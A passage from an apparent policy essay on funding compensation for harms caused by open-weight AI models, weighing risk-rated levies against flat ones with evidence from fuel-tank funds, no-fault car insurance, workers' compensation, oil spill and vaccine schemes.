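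The research needed to improve safeguards is also hard to fund. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI points out that liability is a poor way to finance safety research, because everyone can use the results. Suppose a more durable safeguard costs $30 million to invent and would save each of ten developers $20 million in levies. Together they would save $200 million, but no developer would pay for the safeguard alone.

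Trout suggests adding public money according to how many companies support a project. Under the formula he recommends, the project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If ten developers each gave $1 million, the total would be $100 million, of which the public would pay $90 million. If one developer gave the whole $10 million, the public would add nothing. This is a clever way to find out which research is widely useful, but a compensation fund couldn't afford it on a $105 million levy. Companies might also agree to support each other's projects to collect the public money.

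### Marginal risk and foreign weights

Marginal risk is the extra harm that a release causes beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and other tools. If someone uses a new model to write a threatening email that an old one could have written just as well, the new model caused no extra harm.

Advocates of open weights often rely on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists, and they have some support. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse in 2024 and found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. The US agency NTIA also used marginal risk in its 2024 report, which advised the government to monitor open weights and be ready to act, but not to restrict them yet. In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, the models added only slightly to what other open-weight models could do in biology.

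Both reviews are old by the standards of AI, and we can infer little about the much more capable models of 2026 from a lack of evidence in 2024. Kahn reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned in October 2026 that increasingly powerful open-source models would bring a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI competes with those models, so Altman isn't neutral, but his warning is plausible.

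Although marginal risk is a good guide to whether stopping one release would help, it is a poor basis for deciding who should pay. Suppose five equally good models are each responsible for $12 million of harm. If any one of them disappeared, its users would switch to the other four, so each developer can truthfully say that its release made no difference. A levy based on marginal risk would collect nothing towards the $60 million of harm. Doyle Paroline made much the same argument about the images he possessed, and the US Supreme Court rejected it.

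#### If domestic releases stop

Displacement happens when people who can't get one model use another. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that China had embraced open-weight models, and that researchers believed this was helping it close the gap with the United States. DeepSeek and Z.AI, among others, publish weights that anyone in America can download. An American levy high enough to stop American releases would leave those weights available.

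Suppose the levy stops the release in the original example, and 80% of the people who would have misused the model use a foreign one instead. The levy then prevents only $12 million of harm and costs the developer $50 million of income. If 80% of the harm that safeguards would have prevented also moves to foreign models, safeguards prevent $8 million of harm instead of $40 million, and they cost $10 million. Once more than 75% of that harm moves to foreign models, safeguards on the American model cost more than the harm they prevent.

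This is a serious objection to a high levy on domestic developers alone, but the percentage is unknown and probably varies with the kind of harm. For fake sexual images it may be close to 100%, because older image models are already good enough and people will keep copying them. A levy on new releases would hardly have helped the teacher. For hacking, a new model might be able to do things that no available model can, so blocking it could at least delay the harm. If $60 million of harm would otherwise be spread evenly over five years, a six-month delay would prevent $6 million of it and give companies time to fix their software.

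Civitai's ban on models depicting real people gives a rough idea of how quickly users move. The site imposed the ban in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies, and by July users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. That is about a seventh of the 34,439 celebrity models the Oxford researchers had counted earlier, though others may have moved to places journalists couldn't see. These users changed websites, not countries, and copying an existing file is easier than finding an equally good foreign model. Still, the ban seems to have removed many, but not all, of the models from public view.

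A scheme would reduce displacement if it charged the companies that run models for customers, much as the oil funds charge whoever receives the oil. If the charge depended on risk, an American cloud company would pay the same for a Chinese model as for an equally risky American one, and would have a reason to choose safer models from either country.

Unlike a rule that only tries to prevent harm, a compensation fund can pay the teacher whether the model came from California or Hangzhou, as long as the fund's income doesn't depend entirely on domestic releases.

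### The schemes compared

The table is based on each scheme working roughly as its designers intend. Few of the schemes reward safer releases, which is unsurprising because most were designed to pay victims.

| Scheme | What it costs a developer that releases weights | Does it reward safeguards? | Likely effect on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance for agent operators | Nothing directly | A little, if insurers charge more for agents that use risky models | Small |
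| Cover in victims' own household or cyber policies | Nothing | No | None |
| Vaccine-style fund with immunity | A flat levy, but no lawsuits | No, and it removes any reward that lawsuits provided | More if the levy is low, fewer if it is high |
| Crime-victim fund financed by taxpayers | Nothing, unless the fund sues developers | Only if those lawsuits often succeed | None or small |
| Payments by banks or platforms | Nothing | Not for developers, though banks and platforms have a reason to stop harm | None |
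| Levy of about 0.1% of AI revenue | Very little | No | Hardly any |
| Flat levy on each release | The same for safe and dangerous models | No | A high levy stops good releases along with bad ones |
| Levy equal to expected harm | More for riskier models | Yes, if the tests are accurate | Fewer dangerous releases, but also fewer good ones whose benefits go to others |
| Levy at half of expected harm | Half as much | Yes, if safeguards are cheap compared with the harm they prevent | Keeps more of the good releases, but the fund needs other income |
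| Strict liability for catastrophes | Up to everything it owns, if victims can trace the model | Yes for rich developers, but not for everyday harm | Fewer releases of the most powerful models |
| Shared liability among leading AI companies | A share of what a bankrupt competitor can't pay | Somewhat, through risk scores and pressure from competitors | Unclear, and none for harm by unknown users |

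## What existing funds show about safety

In theory, a flat levy gives an AI developer no reason to add safeguards. In practice, people may take care for other reasons. A petrol station owner might maintain his tanks out of pride, and a careless driver risks his own life. No compensation fund for AI harm exists yet, so nobody has measured how one affects developers, but economists have studied older schemes for decades. The best studies compare a state that changed its rules with neighbours that kept theirs, which is about as close to an experiment as this subject gets.

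### Leaking fuel tanks

Before 1990, nearly all underground fuel tanks in the United States had a single wall of bare steel, which rusts. Leaking petrol can reach drinking water, and a serious clean-up can cost more than a small station is worth. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners to prove that they could pay, by buying private insurance or joining a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a fund. Such funds typically charged owners $100 per tank per year, whether the tank was new and double-walled or old and rusty, and got most of their money from a fuel tax of about a cent per gallon.

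By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund open. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether the price of cover affects how often tanks leak, drawing on records of about 236,000 tanks in three states.

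Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer charged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and added 10% to 20% if there had been an earlier leak. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year sooner cost an owner roughly $2,700 and could save him about $3,300 in premiums, whereas under a state fund he would have saved nothing.

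| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Michigan's annual leak rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's did. Across about 26,000 sites, that is roughly 400 fewer leaks a year, or 3,200 over eight years. At $125,000 per clean-up, Michigan avoided about $400 million in costs.

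This calculation assumes that, without the switch, the number of leaks per 100 sites would have dropped by the same amount in Michigan as in Illinois. But Michigan started with a higher rate, so it had further to fall. If its rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as in Illinois, it would have reached about 3.5, and the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

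About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open. Their owners kept fewer tanks, and the number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed at about one per site, while in Illinois it rose by 31%. The other half came from sites that closed. The sites that closed in Michigan had leaked more often, though the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

The study has weaknesses. Michigan's tanks were older, and a federal deadline in December 1998 forced owners everywhere to upgrade or close old steel tanks, so part of the extra fall might have happened anyway. The records lacked an installation date for 53% of the tanks in Illinois. Owners with private insurance also had a reason to hide leaks, because reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did, since hiding a leak carried a fine of $11,000 a day and inspectors checked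 the site whenever an owner removed a tank. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from one state. Nine others later closed their funds, and the researchers hoped that someone would repeat the work there.

The result is evidence against charging everyone the same price, but not against pooling losses, because private insurance also pools them. Fines after a leak might not have worked as well as premiums. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that small firms can escape such fines by going bankrupt.

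A state fund could have kept its flat fee and refused to pay owners who broke the safety rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers that states with this power did not always use it. Owners and legislators regarded the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the pollution in the ground. Refusing would be even harder for an AI fund, because the person who lost the money would be the teacher in case A, not the developer that broke the rules. The fund would have to pay her and penalise the developer separately.

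### Drivers who can't be sued

Between 1971 and 1976, 16 US states passed "no-fault" car insurance laws. After a minor accident, drivers' own insurers paid for their injuries, and drivers could sue each other only if their losses passed a threshold. Under some proposals for AI, victims would similarly get quick payment in return for giving up lawsuits.

In 1982 the economist Elisabeth Landes compared fatal accident rates across all 50 states from 1967 to 1976. According to Cato Institute's *The Faults of No-Fault*, she estimated that a law barring lawsuits over injuries with less than $500 in medical costs raised fatal accidents by about 4%, and that a $1,500 threshold raised them by more than 10%. She attributed between 376 and 1,009 extra fatal accidents to the new laws.

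In *Re-Analysis of the Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Fatal Crashes*, Zador and Lund (1986) repeated her analysis with more years of data and got the opposite result. They had already criticized her for ignoring changes in drinking ages, speed limits and motorcycle helmet laws, all of which affect road deaths.

Gallo's (1984) *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, compared accident rates before and after 16 states adopted no-fault insurance with rates in the other 34. The trends in fatal accidents differed by only 0.7%, and Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect. But the test could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 7%, so it could easily have missed an extra 50 deaths a year in a state with 1,000 road deaths.

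Later studies mostly support Landes. *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) covered all the states from 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states chose no-fault because of their accident rates. An earlier version, using data that started in 1982, estimated that death rates were 5.5% to 9.9% higher under no-fault, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

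Most no-fault states had made insurance compulsory at the same time, so the earlier researchers could not tell which change mattered. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They estimated that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

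Cohen and Dehejia's results for compulsory insurance are harder to interpret. In their 2003 working paper, which covers 1970 to 1998, compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 12.9%. Each one-point reduction raised road deaths by about 2%, presumably because newly insured drivers took less care. This implies that compulsory insurance raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia compared death rates directly, they found no clear change after states adopted the laws. They suggest that people who still refused to buy insurance drove more carefully because they were now breaking the law. That may be true, but the 5% estimate still looks unreliable.

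*On the Road Again* adds some evidence that compulsory insurance can make people more careless. In US states between 1982 and 2006, road death rates tended to be higher when the law required drivers to buy more insurance. A law requiring operators of AI agents to buy insurance could likewise make some of them more careless, unless insurers checked how they ran their agents.

#### Was it the lawsuits or the prices?

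Road deaths and injuries also rose sharply in Quebec after it adopted no-fault in 1978. *No-Fault Drives Again*, a 1998 law review article, argues that this may have been due largely to flat premiums rather than the loss of lawsuits. Quebec's public fund charged every motorist the same premium. This made insurance much cheaper for young men, who crash more than most people, so more of them could afford to drive. Flat premiums could also explain why an Australasian study found 16% more deaths per driver, since the no-fault schemes there charged them too.

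If this is right, the deaths in Quebec and the leaks in Illinois have a similar explanation. In both places, a public fund charged risky and careful people the same. However, American no-fault states left pricing to private insurers, so flat premiums can't explain the 6% increase there. Cummins and his co-authors recommended keeping no-fault but charging drivers with bad records much more.

Drivers also have a stronger reason to be careful than AI developers do, since they may die in a crash. If some drivers still took less care once they were harder to sue, a developer that risks only its money and reputation might cut back on care even more.

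### Injuries that nobody reports

Employers in many countries must insure their workers against injury. Under experience rating, an employer pays more if its workers have made many claims. A risk-rated AI levy based on past claims would work similarly.

*Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (2007) found moderate evidence that workplaces had fewer injuries when premiums depended more strongly on past claims. It found stronger evidence that injuries fell after inspectors penalised a firm.

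Insurers base premiums on the number of claims rather than the number of injuries. Suppose a factory's claims fall from 20 a year to 15. The owner may have put guards on the machines, or he may have persuaded five injured people not to claim. His premium falls by the same amount either way.

Comparing several outcomes can help show whether firms are preventing injuries or hiding them. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) used seven measures of health and safety. It followed 21,558 firms in Ontario from 1998 to 2007, a period in which the province strengthened its experience rating. If a firm is preventing accidents, serious injuries should fall along with minor ones, so a drop in only the minor injuries, which are easy to hide, is reason to suspect under-reporting.

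Research from the institute that published this study suggests that the incentive may mainly affect what employers do after someone is hurt. Canadian HR Reporter's *Premiums may encourage employers to focus on post-injury events, not prevention* describes the institute's concern that experience rating could even harm prevention in Ontario. Some of what employers do after an injury is useful, such as finding lighter work for someone with a bad back, but it doesn't prevent the injury.

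The advocacy group Injured Workers Online goes further and argues that experience rating gives employers a financial reason to suppress claims. It cites a 2013 report for Ontario's compensation board that called suppression a real problem that nobody could quantify. The group also says that employers give their most dangerous jobs to temporary employment agencies so that the injuries appear on the agencies' records. It campaigns for injured workers, so it isn't neutral, but both tactics would save an employer money.

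An AI developer would find it harder than an employer to suppress claims. An injured worker may fear losing his job, but the teacher doesn't work for the developer and can claim without its permission. A developer could still hide its connection to the harm, for example by refusing to release the training records that some ancestry tests need. It could also copy the agency trick by having a new company with no claims record publish its riskiest models. To prevent this, a fund would have to combine the records of companies in the same group and look closely at who paid for the training.

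### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and tankers spilled much less oil in American waters afterward. The Act also authorized the use of the federal oil spill fund, which collected the same tax on every barrel no matter how safe the ship was. So the flat tax evidently didn't stop tankers from becoming safer.

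But the fund was only one part of the Act. The Act also raised the main limit on a tanker owner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the ship's size. It required new tankers to have double hulls and gave owners until 2015 to phase out tankers without them. Any of these changes could have reduced spills.

Tankers were also becoming safer elsewhere. ITOPF, which helps shipowners respond to spills, counts about 25 large tanker spills a year worldwide in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s and 8 in the 1990s. Most of that improvement came before the Act, so a simple comparison of American spills before and after 1990 would overstate the Act's effect.

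The evidence for the double hulls is better. In 2011, Yip, Talley and Jin estimated from US accident records that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. This supports a construction standard, but is of little use in judging compensation funds.

The tax also fell on refineries and importers, although the ship's owner and crew were usually the ones who could prevent a spill. Even a tax that varied with risk would have affected owners and crews only indirectly, through refineries' choice of ships. Lawmakers relied on liability and safety rules to make owners careful, and used the tax to make sure money was available. An AI fund could work the same way, but only alongside some equivalent of those liability and safety rules.

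### Vaccines without lawsuits

The 1986 US law that created the vaccine fund also limited lawsuits against manufacturers. If lawsuits were the main thing keeping vaccines safe, vaccines should have become more dangerous afterwards.

Vaccines became safer in some respects. During the 1990s, American doctors switched to a new whooping cough vaccine that caused fewer fevers and other reactions than the old one, which had led to many of the lawsuits. It is hard to say why. Manufacturers may have started developing the new vaccine because of the earlier lawsuits, and Japan had been using vaccines of this type since 1981.

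The 1986 Act also required doctors to report certain reactions, and in 1990 the government opened a national system to collect the reports. In August 1998, regulators approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus. By July 1999, reports of a dangerous bowel blockage in babies had led health officials to recommend suspending its use, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Monitoring caught the problem in about a year, probably faster than lawsuits would have.

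The effect of limiting lawsuits is hard to separate from the effect of better monitoring because the same law introduced both. The law applied nationwide, so there is no comparison state like Illinois. Other countries are poor comparisons because their vaccines, prices and health systems differ. Serious reactions are so rare that even a large percentage increase might be hard to detect.

The Act's effect on supply is also unclear. Vaccines remained available after it passed, but the country still ran short of several routine childhood vaccines in 2001 and 2002, when some manufacturers stopped making them or had production problems, which protection from lawsuits doesn't fix.

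Vaccine safety since 1986 is weak evidence that giving AI developers immunity would be safe, because open-weight models usually have no approval process or national monitoring to take the place of lawsuits.

### How much carries over to AI

The Michigan study is the most useful of these for designing a levy, because it compares a flat price with a risk-rated one. But fuel tanks are much easier to insure than AI models.

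| | Fuel tank | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reduce the risk? | The owner, at a fixed address | The developer before release, and anyone with a copy afterwards |
| What can an insurer check? | Age, material and number of walls | Test results, which may not predict what strangers will do |
| How quickly do insurers learn? | Several sites in every hundred leak each year | Slowly, since few victims can identify the model |
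| What can the payer do after a warning? | Replace the tank | Improve the next model, but not recall this one |

Tank owners in Michigan replaced old tanks because that lowered their premium the next year. A developer can't similarly replace weights that people have already downloaded, so its charge would have to depend mainly on tests done before release.

Companies that run open-weight models for customers are much more like tank owners. They have an address and a bank account, an insurer can inspect their safeguards, and they can quickly replace a risky model with a safer one. The start-up in case C might have changed its chatbot's base model to get a lower premium. Fraud losses fell after Britain's refund rule made payment firms cover them, which suggests that charging such companies could work. Neither the tank result nor the British one is much evidence about people who run models at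 home, since they would pay no premium.

The motor studies mainly point to a risk in granting immunity from lawsuits. No-fault laws took away lawsuits that injured drivers could often have won, and deaths probably rose as a result. Victims of open-weight models currently have few lawsuits they could win, so this risk would matter more if the law first made developers liable and then took that liability away.

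An AI fund's effect on developers would be hard to measure. Cohen and Dehejia needed nearly three decades of data from the whole United States to estimate a 6% change in deaths, and researchers still argue about such figures. Few organisations release powerful open-weight models, and each new model differs from the last. Researchers would learn more from the companies that run these models, because there are many more of them. A fund could introduce risk-rated charges for half of those companies a year before the rest, and researchers could check whether the first half switched to safer models or had fewer claims.
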